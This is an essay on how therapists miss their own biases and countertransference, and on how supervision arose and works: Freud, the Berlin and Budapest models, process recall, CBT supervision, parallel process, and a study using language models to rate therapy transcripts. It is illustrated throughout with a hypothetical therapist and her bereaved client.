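A therapist who reads these studies may think they apply more to her colleagues than to herself. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) showed in *The Bias Blind Spot* that people tend to see bias in others more readily than in themselves. In their first survey, 24 Stanford students read descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances, and rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they and the average American showed each one. The students gave themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75. When another class compared themselves with their classmates, the gap was smaller (5.05 against 5.85).

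The researchers then tried telling people about a bias just after they had shown it. They asked 91 students to rate themselves on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than the average student. The students then read that 70 to 80% of people do this, and were asked how an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 (24%) thought it would be less flattering. The rest said their ratings were accurate or even too modest. Some of them were right, but if about half of the 91 were better than average, then about 33 of the 79 were not, which is more than the 19 who expected a less flattering result.

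People miss their own biases partly because they want to think well of themselves. Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, adds two other causes. The first is that people look inward for signs of their own bias and conclude that they are unbiased if they find none. Bias tends to work outside awareness, so even an honest search can miss it. People can't look inside anyone else, so they judge others by their behavior. The second cause is that people assume they see things as they are, which makes anyone who disagrees look biased.

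If someone asked Ruth whether guilt was affecting her work with Martin, she would think of her concern for him. That concern is real, but guilt could be affecting her work too. A colleague, who can't see her thoughts, would check how long the sessions ran. If her supervisor objected to their length, Ruth might decide that the supervisor was being rigid.

Later research supports the main finding. In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) repeated the work with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States, and registered their plans before collecting the data. Participants again rated themselves as less biased than others, by about one standard deviation, a large difference in psychology. After reading about people's tendency to rate themselves above average, 79% of one sample and 82% of another still admitted no bias.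 These percentages include people who had not rated themselves above average, so they are not strictly comparable with the 2002 figures.

The replications corrected the original study on one point. Pronin and colleagues had found no gap between how people judged themselves and others on procrastination, fear of public speaking, or underestimating how long a task will take, all failings that people eventually notice. In the larger samples, people were somewhat more lenient with themselves about these failings, though the difference was about a third as large as it was for bias. People therefore seem to admit a mistake more easily when they notice its effects. None of this research studied therapists at work, but if the pattern carries over, Ruth would more readily recognise a cold remark that made a client walk out than extra minutes that a client thanks her for.

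### How much therapists can see

Therapists can recognise some of their own countertransference, even though the classical definition describes it as unconscious. The experts whom Hayes interviewed recognised theirs in most sessions. In *Patterns of Consistency and Deviation in Therapists' Countertransference Feelings*, Holmqvist (2001) had nine therapists record their feelings about 28 patients on a checklist after each session, which shows that therapists can report a good deal when asked regularly.

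Therapists' reports of their own reactions don't show whether they notice most of those reactions or only a small fraction. Repeated checklists partly solve this problem, because a researcher can compare a therapist's feelings about one patient with her usual pattern. If a therapist named Ruth ticks "affectionate" for nearly every patient, ticking it for her patient Martin means little. But if she ticks it only for him, and more often each month, the checklists will show the change even if she has never noticed it, as long as she reports each day's feelings honestly.

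Therapists also seem able to learn self-insight, at least in part. Heimann got trainees to attend to feelings they had tried to suppress, and teachers of psychotherapy have since designed courses that help trainees recognise their reactions and reflect on them. It is less clear whether better insight leads to better conduct. The 2018 meta-analyses linked good management of countertransference to better outcomes, yet the more insightful trainees in Dadlani's small study showed more countertransference behaviour. Perhaps they noticed more of it, or perhaps trainees who talked openly about their reactions gave the supervisor more reason to rate them high on both insight and countertransference behaviour. Either way, knowing about a reaction did not reliably stop them from acting on it.

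### When a denial counts as proof

Suppose Ruth's supervisor learns of the long sessions and suggests that they are about her father. If Ruth agrees, the supervisor takes that as confirmation, but if she disagrees, the supervisor may reply that people always deny their unconscious conflicts. The idea is then unfalsifiable, because nothing Ruth says can count against it.

The psychologist John Shlien made a related complaint about transference in *A Countertheory of Transference* (1987), calling it a fiction that therapists invented and maintain to protect themselves from the consequences of their own behaviour. On his view, a therapist who has been cold to a client can dismiss the client's anger as a leftover from childhood. A supervisor can misuse countertransference in the same way, by treating a supervisee's honest disagreement as a symptom. A concept can be misused and still describe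 something real, but supervisors need some rule for deciding how much weight to give a supervisee's denial.

If a practitioner's "yes" would make a supervisor more confident in her idea about the practitioner, a "no" must make her less confident. In probability theory, her present confidence has to equal the average of her confidence after each answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thinks there is a 50% chance that Ruth's father explains the long sessions. If he does, Ruth has a 40% chance of agreeing, and if he doesn't, a 5% chance. Agreement would then raise the supervisor's confidence to about 89%, and a denial would lower it to about 39%. The denial is weaker evidence because many people deny biases that they have, but it still counts against the idea. If the supervisor treats a heated denial as a sign that she is right, she has to count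 a calm denial more strongly against the idea.

Better evidence would come from outside the conversation. Notes or recordings of when Ruth finishes with each client would show whether Martin is an exception. Her other cases could then help separate the explanations. If she runs over with every recently bereaved client, the cause is more likely to be a habit or a view about grief. If she runs over with grateful clients of any age, her wish to feel needed is the better guess. If she runs over only with older men who live alone, whether or not they thank her, the explanation about her father becomes more likely. Before looking, the supervisor should write down what she expects and what would change her mind, or she will be able to fit any pattern to the theory she already holds.

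Ruth should test her own reason too. She could tell Martin that they will finish on time for the next two months, and have him fill in a short questionnaire each week. If he starts bringing up his wife earlier in the hour and does no worse, he probably didn't need the extra time. If he gets worse, Ruth's case for the extra time looks stronger, although a single client might have got better or worse over two months anyway. The link with her father would still be the hardest part to establish. Ruth might come to accept it and be wrong, since an explanation can feel convincing without being true. Allen found his colleagues' account of his impatience persuasive, but he and his colleagues could check it only against his own description of the sessions.

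## From self-analysis to an outside supervisor

Freud's first remedy for countertransference was for analysts to examine themselves. In a 1910 lecture, published in *Collected Papers, Volume II* (Freud, 1924), he said that patients influence the doctor's unconscious feelings, and that analysts were almost ready to require every doctor to recognise and overcome this "counter-transference" in himself. Analysts who compared experiences had noticed that an analyst gets no further with his patients than his own complexes and resistances allow. (A complex is a group of emotionally charged ideas, and resistance is whatever keeps such ideas out of awareness.) Freud therefore wanted each analyst to begin with a self-analysis and to keep deepening it while he treated patients. He said that anyone who failed at this should consider himself unable to treat neurotic patients by analysis.

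If an analyst's complexes limit what he can see in a patient, though, they should also limit what he can see in himself. Freud asked each analyst to solve this problem alone, even though analysts had discovered it by comparing notes.

### The blind spot and the training analysis

In a 1912 paper of advice to physicians, Freud explained in more detail how the damage happens. He wanted the analyst to listen with evenly distributed attention instead of picking out what seemed important, because an analyst who follows his expectations finds only what he already knows. He compared the analyst's unconscious to a telephone receiver, which turns electrical vibrations back into sound. A repression in the analyst would be like a fault in the receiver. Freud thought it would distort the patient's message far more than any deliberate selection by the analyst.

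Freud wrote that every unresolved repression in the doctor is what Wilhelm Stekel, one of his early followers in Vienna, had "well named a 'blind spot'" in the doctor's perception. The metaphor comes from the eye, which has no receptors where the optic nerve leaves the retina. People don't notice the gap because the brain fills it in from the surroundings. Staring harder with the same eye doesn't reveal what is missing, but opening the other eye does.

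Years earlier, when people asked Freud how to become an analyst, he told them to analyse their own dreams. He now thought this was enough for many people, but that some could not interpret their dreams without help. He praised the analysts in Zurich for insisting that anyone who wants to analyse others should first be analysed by a competent person. Analysts came to call this a training analysis. Freud expected the learner to discover what was hidden in his mind faster this way, with less distress, and with a conviction he could not get from books and lectures. An analyst who skipped it might mistake a peculiarity of his own for a general scientific theory, as Ruth might if she decided that bereaved men need longer sessions.

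But the analysis with another person was temporary. Freud expected the analysis of a basically healthy learner to remain incomplete, and wanted the learner to continue with self-analysis afterwards, always expecting to find something new. The new material might well concern a patient the learner had not yet met. If Ruth had finished a training analysis while her father was still well, it could not have dealt with the guilt she later felt over failing to visit.

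Freud did not propose in either passage that a colleague should review an analyst's cases, but he did review another doctor's treatment in a 1910 paper on "wild" psychoanalysis. A divorced woman in her late forties told him that a young doctor had blamed her anxiety on the loss of sex with her husband and had said she could recover only by going back to him, taking a lover or satisfying herself. Freud criticised both the theory and the advice, but he warned that patients often give distorted accounts of their doctors, and he had never met this one. He had heard only the patient's side, whereas a supervisor usually hears only the practitioner's.

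Freud said little about supervision in his later work either. Rowan (2002), in *The Problematic Shadow of Super-Vision in Analytic Supervision*, finds that even in *The Question of Lay Analysis*, Freud only acknowledged that beginners could discuss their cases with more experienced colleagues.

### Supervised cases in Berlin

Supervision became a formal part of training at the Berlin Psychoanalytic Polyclinic. Max Eitingon, a doctor who helped found the clinic in 1920 and paid for it, had undergone one of the first training analyses, five weeks with Freud in 1908 and 1909.

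Novices treated many of the clinic's patients. In "control analysis", an experienced analyst followed a novice's treatment of a patient. Rath (2008), in *Psychoanalysieren unter Kontrolle*, writes that the clinic introduced this practice because it had a responsibility to the patients and because the novices needed training and correction. Freud's remedies protected patients only indirectly, by improving the doctor. A control analyst heard about a treatment while there was still time to change it, so she could help that particular patient.

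The clinic also required a personal analysis. Eitingon wrote in his 1922 report that nobody should aspire to practise analysis without having undergone it (quoted in the Israel Psychoanalytic Society's biography *Eitingon, Dr. Max*). Students took lectures and courses first and underwent their own analysis in the second half of the training. In 1923 Eitingon introduced training guidelines and a six-member teaching committee. The German Psychoanalytic Society's *Chronik 1907 1958* describes Berlin as the first institution where people could learn psychoanalysis systematically. In 1925 Eitingon proposed the Berlin system as an international standard. Bawdekar's *Variations in the Eitingon Training Model* describes it as still the most common model in the International Psychoanalytical Association, alongside a French and a Uruguayan one.

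Personal analysis and supervised cases prepare a therapist in different ways. In personal analysis, Ruth might learn that lonely old men make her feel guilty. This would be useful with many clients, but she would have to notice for herself when it applied. In supervision, she would have to explain what she did with her client Martin on Tuesday. Even if she were still unaware of the guilt, her supervisor could question the decision it led to.

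The control analyst still depended on the trainee's account. In his 1912 paper, Freud had told analysts to trust their memories and not to take full notes during sessions, because they would misremember only where some personal consideration had intervened. He meant to reassure them, but his claim should worry a supervisor, who most needs an accurate account on those occasions.

### The case for Budapest

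Analysts in Budapest agreed that trainees should have supervised cases, but they wanted the trainee's own analyst to supervise the first one. Vilma Kovács, who led the seminar on technique there, made the argument in *Training- and Control-Analysis* (Kovács, 1936). Soreanu explains in *Supervision for Our Times* that Kovács had tried supervising trainees she had not analysed. She did not know their characters or usual reactions, so she could not tell from what point of view they were judging their patients. She found such supervision superficial because it could improve a trainee's technique without addressing the countertransference.

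Suppose Ruth has her own therapist, who knows about her father but not about Martin's long sessions. Her supervisor hears about Martin but doesn't know about her father. Neither knows enough to connect Martin with her father, and each may assume the other is dealing with Ruth's feelings. One person in both roles could make the connection if Ruth mentioned the long sessions.

Trainees in Budapest sometimes stayed on the couch to talk about their patients, saying whatever came to mind, as they did in their own analysis. This was meant to bring out reactions that would be missing from a prepared case report. Other analysts or groups could supervise their later cases, so trainees did not depend on one person's judgment throughout. Sándor Ferenczi, the leading analyst in Budapest, objected to strictly separating analysis from supervision because he thought it would limit how students could learn.

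### The case for separate people

Helene Deutsch, an analyst in Vienna, gave one reason for separating the roles of training analyst and control analyst. In *Control Analysis*, she describes the control analyst as the institute's responsible agent, who must report on whether the trainee is fit to practise. She thought this report mattered most when the training analyst had doubts about the trainee. The institute would then get a second opinion from someone who had followed the trainee's work with a patient, instead of hearing the same person's doubts twice.

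An outside supervisor is also more independent, which is a reason to use one whether or not anyone in Berlin put it this way. An analyst who supervises her own patient already has a theory about that patient. If Ruth had spent three years talking to her analyst about her father, the analyst would probably attribute the long sessions to him, even if the real cause was a lax habit. The analyst would also have feelings about Ruth, and might be too proud of her progress to suspect her work. A supervisor who had never heard of the father would be less likely to impose a false personal explanation, though she would also be slower to find a true one.

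A trainee may also have reason to keep quiet if the person who hears her secrets decides whether she qualifies. Ruth might not admit that she enjoys Martin's gratitude if the admission could appear in her assessment. This is a serious objection to combining the roles, but even a trainee with a different person in each role could have no one to speak to in confidence, because training analysts in many institutes also reported on their trainees' progress. Most institutes abandoned this practice only in recent decades.

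The same arrangement can leave a trainee little room to disagree, because one person interprets her feelings, corrects her work and influences her career. Hanns Sachs, Berlin's first training analyst, was already aware of the danger of indoctrination, according to Fine. Sachs wrote that future analysts must learn to see what others "easily, willingly and permanently overlook", even against their own wishes, and compared this training to a novitiate in the church. A trainee taught this way may also come to adopt whatever views her teacher holds.

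Soreanu doubts that a second person solves this. She draws on a short piece by Ferenczi about a man who tamed a wild horse by switching rapidly between gentle stroking and shouted commands. In her view, any supervisor, including one who isn't the trainee's analyst, can win a trainee's obedience with a similar mix of affection and authority. She is right that separating the roles of analyst and supervisor doesn't remove the supervisor's authority, but it does give the trainee someone else to complain to.

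The two sides also agreed on more than their rivalry suggests. Michael Balint, a Hungarian analyst who had moved to England, recalled the debates in *On the Psycho-Analytic Training System* (Balint, 1948). In a passage that Soreanu quotes, he distinguishes *Kontrollanalyse*, analysing the trainee's countertransference to a patient, from *Analysenkontrolle*, teaching the trainee to analyse someone whose problems differed from her own. According to Balint, it soon became clear that the trainee's analyst was the best person for the first task and the wrong person for the second.

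Soreanu points out that institutes accepted this principle but never formally provided for the first task. The Berlin model still became the standard. She attributes the long silence about Budapest to the scattering of analysts by war and emigration, the break between Freud and Ferenczi, and young institutions that were too weak for open debate. None of these reasons concerns which arrangement was better for patients.

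### Teach or treat

When the roles are separate, a supervisor who notices a trainee's personal reaction has to decide how to respond, a question supervisors came to call "teach or treat". Ruth's supervisor could teach her how to warn Martin that ten minutes remain, and discuss why a bereaved man might save the worst for last. Or she could ask Ruth whom Martin reminds her of, and spend the hour on Ruth's father.

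The case for teaching is that Ruth came for help with her cases and did not agree to become a patient. Time spent on her childhood also leaves less time for Martin, who has no one else there to represent him. The case for some treatment is that, with teaching alone, Ruth might learn to finish sessions on time but start answering Martin's messages at night, because she would still need to feel needed.

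Deutsch wanted to leave theory entirely to seminars and discussion evenings, so that the supervisor in control analysis could concentrate on the case as a substitute for clinical observation.

Some current writers reject a strict division between the two tasks. Soreanu cites the Israeli analyst Emanuel Berman, who argued in 2000 that it is an illusion to think a trainee's own analysis can take care of countertransference. She adds that assigning feelings to the analyst and technique to the supervisor can look like good boundaries but serve to avoid a difficult subject. Whether or not one accepts her theory of defences, Ruth's reaction to Martin affects her decisions about him, so anyone who discusses those decisions with her will encounter that reaction.

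Soreanu describes a supervisor and an analyst who had worked together for six years. The analyst arrived distressed because a severely traumatised patient, whom she had seen twice a week for over two years, intended to stop. She called him one of her most important patients, perhaps the most important. The supervisor asked whether she read Thomas Mann, and reminded her that in *The Magic Mountain*, a novel set in a tuberculosis clinic, the sickest patients have the highest standing. The analyst realised she had been ranking her patients by how ill they were. She later said the image often came back to her and had changed how she saw all her cases.

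This supervisor was not the analyst's own analyst, but the two had discussed four of the analyst's cases, and the supervisor had watched her work in group supervision for two years. This gave the supervisor some of the knowledge that Kovács thought only a training analyst could have. Her remark was about how the analyst treated her patients, and Soreanu describes no inquiry into the analyst's childhood. Yet Soreanu compares the remark's effect to that of an analytic interpretation, which shows how easily teaching can turn into treatment. The example is limited evidence because the only sign of success is the analyst's own report, which does not show whether any of her patients benefited.

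Balint found another way to discuss countertransference without making one person both therapist and supervisor. In the 1950s he developed groups in England in which doctors described difficult cases without notes, and colleagues and a group leader helped them examine their reactions. Yet he too hoped the groups would go beyond instruction and lastingly change the doctors' personalities.

Soreanu does not want to revive the Budapest arrangement. Her example suggests dividing the work by purpose, with the supervisor discussing a reaction only as it affects the client and leaving its history to the practitioner's own therapy. Ruth's supervisor could ask what the extra time is for and what Ruth feels when the hour is nearly over. If Ruth mentioned her father, the supervisor could agree that he matters, suggest she discuss him with a therapist, and return to Martin. The arguments for this division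 remain mostly theoretical. In *Psychoanalytic supervision in the new millennium*, Watkins (2016) wrote that the field still needed to establish an evidence base for supervisory practice.

The balance also changes once a practitioner qualifies. Rath distinguishes control analysis during training from control analysis that continues throughout an analyst's working life. Ruth's supervisor does not decide whether Ruth may practise, so Ruth has less to fear than a trainee would from telling her supervisor about the long sessions.

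## How a supervisor detects what the practitioner missed

Ruth's supervisor depends on what Ruth tells her, but her distance from Martin also protects her judgment. He doesn't thank the supervisor at the door or tell her that nobody else listens to him, so she has less reason than Ruth to want his sessions to continue.

The American psychoanalyst Nancy McWilliams (2021), in *Psychoanalytic Supervision*, writes that supervisors hear a therapy "at one remove" from its emotional intensity, and so may judge it more objectively than the therapist can. In her view, the supervisor's position gives this advantage even over a skilled therapist. Even an excellent therapist, unlike the supervisor, would have to tell Martin in person to go home at the end of the hour.

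### The supervisor's advantages

A supervisor hears about each client less often than the therapist sees him, which makes slow change easier to notice. McWilliams compares the supervisor to a visiting grandparent who is struck by how much a child has grown. Ruth got used to Martin's longer sessions gradually, but a supervisor who heard about one session from each month would see the overrun grow from ten minutes to twenty-five. This distance can also help a supervisor notice progress. One of McWilliams's supervisees had a client who told her boyfriend, for the first time, that his criticism hurt her. The supervisee called this a "baby step" because he assumed she was as independent as he was and missed how hard it had been for her.

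The supervisor also has more time to think. When Martin brings up his wife's last week in hospital, Ruth has a few seconds to respond while he watches her. Her supervisor can spend half an hour on the same moment and consider several replies. The supervisor can also compare Martin with Ruth's other clients, and if she supervises several therapists, she knows how they treat widowers who don't want to leave.

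The supervisor's personal conflicts also differ from Ruth's. If she has no guilt about a lonely father, Martin's empty evenings will probably affect her less. This difference helps less the more the two women's blind spots overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth misses 40 of every 100 problems in her cases, and that her supervisor would also miss 40 if she had the same facts. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss only 16 of the same problems. But if similar backgrounds lead the supervisor to miss 30 of the 40 that Ruth misses, both will miss those 30.

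A supervisor can notice what a therapist missed even when she holds similar views to the therapist and the client. One of McWilliams's students was treating a bright, anxious man whose political views she shared. She didn't recognise that some of his fears were psychotic, and she worried that McWilliams was criticising their politics. McWilliams held similar views, but she noticed that the man could not reflect on his all-or-nothing picture of his opponents, whereas the student could see that her own opponents might mean well.

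### Signs in the therapist's account

A supervisor can't observe Ruth's guilt directly, so she has to look for its effects on what Ruth says and does. *Managing Transference and Countertransference in Cognitive Behavioral Supervision* (2022) treats any change in a therapist's usual behaviour as a possible sign of an emotional reaction. Its examples include a changed tone of voice, thinking about a patient too much between sessions, avoiding his emails and having trouble ending his sessions. Several signs would appear in Ruth's case, though each could have an innocent explanation.

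| Sign | How it appears with Martin | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A departure from usual practice | He alone gets 75 minutes, and Ruth doesn't charge for the extra time | His grief may call for longer sessions |
| Unusual warmth or irritation | Ruth speaks of him with obvious fondness | He is likeable |
| A gap in the account | Ruth never mentions how his sessions end | Therapists rarely report routine details |
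| A client who is seldom discussed | Ruth has mentioned him at two of about ten supervision meetings | Other clients may need more attention |

The supervisor could notice the first sign only after someone told her how long the sessions ran. She could notice the others just by listening to Ruth, but they are weaker evidence.

In *My Approach to Supervision*, the therapist John Rowan suggests asking whether a therapist has a favourite client, to find out whether she needs something from her work, such as admiration or relief from guilt. The 2022 paper on cognitive behavioural supervision mentions therapists who talk about a patient in superlatives or feel too sorry for him.

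McWilliams describes a supervisee who was charmed by a seductive woman with a history of cruelty and no remorse for it. He told his supervision group that she was beautiful, sensitive and misunderstood. The other members grew uncomfortable, and one teased him about how well she had fed his vanity. Others said they were curious why they disliked a woman he had presented as lovely. They knew the same facts about her past, but she had never charmed them. He kept defending her until she asked him to lie to the clinic to get her a lower fee. The group's dislike was a reason to reexamine his view of her, and her request was better evidence that he had misjudged her.

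Supervisors may also notice harm from a therapist's friendliness that the therapist overlooks. *Utilizing Interpersonal Process Recall in Clinical Supervision to Address Counselor Countertransference* (Lloyd-Hazlett and Foster, 2014) describes a study by Ligiero and Gelso of 50 trainee therapists and their supervisors. "Positive" countertransference behaviour, such as agreeing with a client too much or befriending them, was associated with a weaker bond between therapist and client, but only when supervisors rated the bond. The supervisors may have judged the bond more accurately, or they may have rated it lower because they disapproved of the trainees' manner. Ratings from the clients would have helped to decide between these explanations.

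Therapists often leave gaps in their accounts by being vague. McWilliams finds that supervisees who bring no recording may say "I expressed support" and leave out what they said. She then asks for their actual words. Ruth's supervisor could ask what Ruth said when the fifty minutes were up, since "he's doing well" leaves that out.

Supervisors find it harder to notice when a practitioner never mentions a client. Many training programmes therefore require trainees to discuss every client regularly, even when the work seems to be going well. Ruth is qualified and chooses whom to discuss, so her supervisor would need to go through the whole client list with her from time to time.

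None of these signs proves countertransference. Rowan distinguishes blind spots, which come from the therapist's own inner life, from "dumb spots", which come from a lack of knowledge or skill. McWilliams warns that a supervisor who treats every error as emotional may deprive a therapist of information and make her self-conscious. Ruth may simply never have learned how to close a session when a client has just started to cry. Her supervisor could teach her a way to do it and see whether the sessions still run long. If they did, even after Ruth had used the method successfully with other clients, ignorance would be a less likely cause.

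### From recollection to recordings

Ruth can describe a session from memory, but she will leave out whatever she didn't notice or think important. Process notes, which record what each person said, give more detail but come from the same memory. Ruth might write down everything Martin said about the hospital but not that he said it after his time was up.

A recording doesn't depend on Ruth's memory. Rowan asks supervisees to play seven or eight minutes of a session, and he finds that tapes often reveal things that never appear in notes. But if Ruth picked a good conversation from the middle of the hour, her supervisor wouldn't hear the ending, although the length of the full recording would show that the session ran over. McWilliams says recording makes trainees more anxious at first, though they may get used to it.

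In live supervision, the supervisor watches the session and can intervene before it ends. McWilliams describes a version developed by Feinstein in which the trainee first watches the supervisor treat a patient, and the two discuss why the supervisor acted as she did. The trainee then treats a patient while the supervisor gives feedback, either in the room or through a Bluetooth connection. Feinstein and his colleagues reported that most patients cooperated and that trainees were apprehensive at first but found it useful. Many psychoanalysts avoid live supervision because they fear that the patient will divide his transference between two people. Live supervision can also hide the practitioner's habits. Ruth, for example, would probably finish on time if somebody were watching.

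Symptom scores come from the client, so they can contradict a therapist's favourable account. In Lambert's research, rules based on these scores detected decline far better than therapists did. But the scores don't show why a client is getting worse, and Martin might give cheerful answers to please Ruth, so they would be most useful to her supervisor alongside other material. If Ruth said Martin was doing well but his scores had not improved in five months, the supervisor would have a good reason to ask for a recording of a whole session.

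### Automated assessment of transcripts

Few supervisors can listen to many whole sessions, because an expert often needs longer than the session itself to review one. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do some of this work from transcripts. The study used 420 sessions from two trials with people who had serious mental illnesses. Most of the sessions were cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment in which clients learn to test unhelpful thoughts and change what they do.

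The models judged whether the therapist had acted appropriately on each of 60 items, such as setting an agenda and reviewing homework. In the most successful method, a model took one category of items at a time, found the relevant passages and assessed them against the items before giving a score. Two human experts had rated 30 of the sessions, ten of them jointly. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.71 between the two experts and 0.46 between the experts and the researchers' preferred model. In a separate trial, this model scored CBT sessions significantly higher than supportive conversations on four of five CBT skills. The same therapist had delivered both treatments, so differences between therapists could not explain the result.

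These scores measure fidelity, meaning how well a therapist follows a method, not countertransference. Some items concern understanding and collaboration, which a therapist's feelings could affect, but a low score would not show why she did badly. Ruth could also score well for understanding in a session with Martin that overran to 75 minutes, so a high score would not show that her judgment was sound. The models process only text, so they could not detect the change in her voice when he mentioned going home, and they scored each session without comparing it with her sessions with other clients. Her appointment times would show the overruns more directly than a fidelity score. Pillai and colleagues recommend their system as an aid to human supervisors and warn against using it to make decisions about a therapist's competence.

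### Interpersonal process recall

A recording shows what Ruth did, but not what she felt at the time. In interpersonal process recall, a method that the American psychologist Norman Kagan and his colleagues developed, the therapist watches or listens to a session and tries to remember her thoughts and feelings at particular moments. Lloyd-Hazlett and Foster divide the method into four steps:

1. The supervisor explains that more happens in a session than any therapist can attend to, and that they will explore what the therapist may have missed.
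2. They play part of the recording, and either of them can stop it at a moment that seems upsetting, surprising or confusing.
3. The supervisor asks short questions in the past tense about what the therapist was experiencing. She might ask what the therapist wanted to say, what risk she saw in saying it, or what she wanted to hear from the client.
4. They finish once the therapist has explored the moment to some resolution. The supervisor also watches for mismatches between the therapist's words and her manner, and leaves time to discuss them.

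The supervisor uses the replay to help the therapist recall what they felt during the session, rather than to teach what they should have done. Lloyd-Hazlett and Foster give the example of Baxter, a master's student who often felt "stuck" with client families and said that all her clients liked her. She had become defensive when her supervisor raised the problem before. Watching a session with a family who had lost a grandparent, Baxter saw that she had steered them towards happy memories after only a few minutes of grief. She recalled feeling uncomfortable and wanting to rescue everyone, including herself. Further questions led her to the death of her own grandmother, when she had felt responsible for keeping up her family's hopes.

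Ruth and her supervisor could stop the recording when Martin first mentions the hospital. The supervisor might ask what Ruth wanted to say, and Ruth might remember that she was ready to say "we have to stop" but imagined his face falling. This memory would be more informative than her saying only that she is fond of him, because it connects a feeling to a decision.

The practitioner's memory could still be wrong. The recording can confirm that she fell silent or changed the subject, but she reconstructs the feeling afterwards, and her supervisor's questions may suggest an answer. Baxter's case has the same weakness. She changed the subject on tape, but only her own account links this to her grandmother, and the example ends before her next session with the family.

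### Cognitive behavioural supervision

Therapists can have these reactions whether or not they accept psychoanalytic theory. The 2022 paper on cognitive behavioural supervision cites a survey by Betan and colleagues in which 181 American psychiatrists and psychologists each described their responses to one randomly selected patient. The researchers found eight patterns of response, including protective, helpless and critical ones, and these did not depend on the therapists' theoretical orientation.

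Cognitive behavioural supervisors keep the word "countertransference" but explain it through the therapist's learned beliefs and her "automatic thoughts" in a session. They use methods therapists already know from treating patients. Ruth's supervisor would first ask her to describe the end of one session in detail, including her mood, any physical tension and what went through her mind. Suppose Ruth remembers thinking, "If I stop him now, he'll feel abandoned." The supervisor would ask what evidence supports this, whether her other bereaved clients feel abandoned when she finishes on time, and what else Martin might feel. She would help Ruth find a more accurate thought, perhaps that he may be disappointed and can still come back next week. They would then agree on a plan for the next session and later review how it went.

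They might also act out the ending. Ruth would play Martin while her supervisor played Ruth, and then they would swap roles. As Martin, Ruth might discover that a clear ending felt less cruel than she expected, or that the constant extensions made her feel she had to keep talking. This would give her ideas about Martin but no proof, since her portrayal would reflect how she already saw him. For homework, she could write down her automatic thoughts about him and look for alternatives.

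This approach lets a supervisor address Ruth's behaviour without first proving that it comes from her father. The 2022 paper suggests that the supervisor can still explore the past by asking when the therapist has felt similar emotions before, and even by having her imagine a better ending to that earlier event. It acknowledges that a supervisee may then feel that her supervisor is treating her as a patient, which is the old "teach or treat" problem. It supports these techniques mainly with illustrative cases, so it doesn't establish that they work better than process recall or a psychoanalytic discussion.

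### Parallel process

Some supervisors also look for evidence in how the therapist behaves towards them. Suppose Ruth spends most of a supervision meeting on routine matters and brings up Martin as she is putting on her coat. Her supervisor finds this interesting and lets the meeting run ten minutes over. Martin does the same thing to Ruth. This illustrates parallel process, the claim that patterns between client and therapist reappear between therapist and supervisor.

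The American analyst Harold Searles described a "reflection process" in 1955. According to Pollack's summary in *Parallel Process* (1990), Searles thought it began when the therapy touched on something that made the patient very anxious, which stirred up the therapist's anxiety about a similar part of his own personality. The therapist copes by unconsciously identifying with the patient's defence or with its complement, and then acts this out in supervision. A therapist with a confused patient may present the case in a confused way, while one whose patient constantly accuses him may arrive feeling accused. Searles therefore thought the supervisor's feelings could reveal something about the therapy that the therapist had been unable to report.

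In 1958, Ekstein and Wallerstein put more emphasis on influence in the other direction. They thought a therapist's difficulties with her supervisor could reappear in her work with a patient, so that each relationship could express the problems of the other. If Ruth's supervisor always gave her extra time and avoided criticising her, Ruth might treat Martin the same way. A supervisor who noticed the resemblance would have to examine her own conduct as well as Ruth's.

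The idea of parallel process is popular, but research on it has been much scarcer. In a 1986 survey that Pollack cites, about half of a random sample of American Psychological Association members and fellows said they had experienced it in supervision. Doehrman's *Parallel Processes in Supervision and Psychotherapy* (1971) was a small clinical study of student therapists, their supervisors and their patients. Her main hypothesis was that what happened between supervisor and student would affect the student's relationships with patients. She published the work again in 1976. According to CYC-Net, a website on child and youth care, she found that clients improved only when the parallel process was resolved. Resolving it may have helped the clients, but supervision may also become easier when a client improves, and a small clinical study can't readily separate these explanations.

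Pollack tested the resemblance in 30 groups, each with a patient, a therapist and a supervisor. The therapist rated the patient's behaviour in one session, and the supervisor then rated the therapist's behaviour in the next supervision meeting. The two sets of ratings were significantly correlated in 67% of the groups, and across all groups they shared about 20% of their variation. Pollack found no relationship between how anxious the participants felt and whether the parallel appeared, although anxiety is central to Searles's theory.

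He also found that patients and supervisees in general behaved in similar ways. Both seek help, describe their difficulties and listen to suggestions, so their behaviour might match even if nothing passes from one relationship to the other. A stricter test would compare each patient with his own therapist in supervision and then with therapists from other groups. If the correct pairs were no more alike than the mismatched ones, the shared role of being helped could explain the resemblance by itself.

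*Psychoanalytic Constructs in Psychotherapy Supervision*, a later review of data-based research, found 17 studies of the working relationship in supervision but only one of parallel process and one of countertransference. In 2012 the journal *Psychotherapy* published two consecutive articles on parallel process. Tracey, Bludworth and Glidden-Tracey presented evidence for it, and Watkins responded with doubts (Zetzer, 2015, *Parallel Process in Multicultural Supervision*).

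Supervisors may find the pattern because they expect it. A supervision meeting offers many details to compare with a therapy session, and some will match by chance. Under Searles's theory, both a defence and its complement also count as parallels. If Martin is charming, the supervisor could call it a parallel whether Ruth is charming too or behaves like someone who has been charmed. Pollack's design partly guards against this because different people rated the two relationships without having to decide whether the two matched, whereas a supervisor working alone makes both judgments herself.

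The supervisor can guard against her own expectations by checking whether Ruth also brings up other clients at the last minute. If Ruth does this only with Martin, the supervisor has reason to ask how his sessions end, and she can then ask for a recording of one to check Ruth's answer.

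## What supervisors fail to see

Ruth brings the clients who worry her to supervision, and Martin isn't one of them. In five months her supervisor has heard two short reports about him, both saying that he was doing well, so the supervisor has had no reason to ask how long his sessions ran. Any supervisor who relies on the therapist's account has this problem, because the therapist's blind spots also affect what the therapist reports.

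Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth misses 30 of every 100 problems in her cases, and that what she tells her supervisor contains some trace of only 10 of those 30. Even a supervisor who noticed everything in Ruth's account would miss the other 20, because finding them would require information that doesn't come from Ruth.

### Unnoticed and withheld

Ruth has left out the long sessions because she sees nothing in them to report. Therapists also leave things out on purpose. If Ruth had added up the extra minutes and kept quiet out of embarrassment, her supervisor would have heard the same two reports. A gentler supervisor might persuade an embarrassed therapist to talk, but would learn nothing more from one who hasn't noticed anything.

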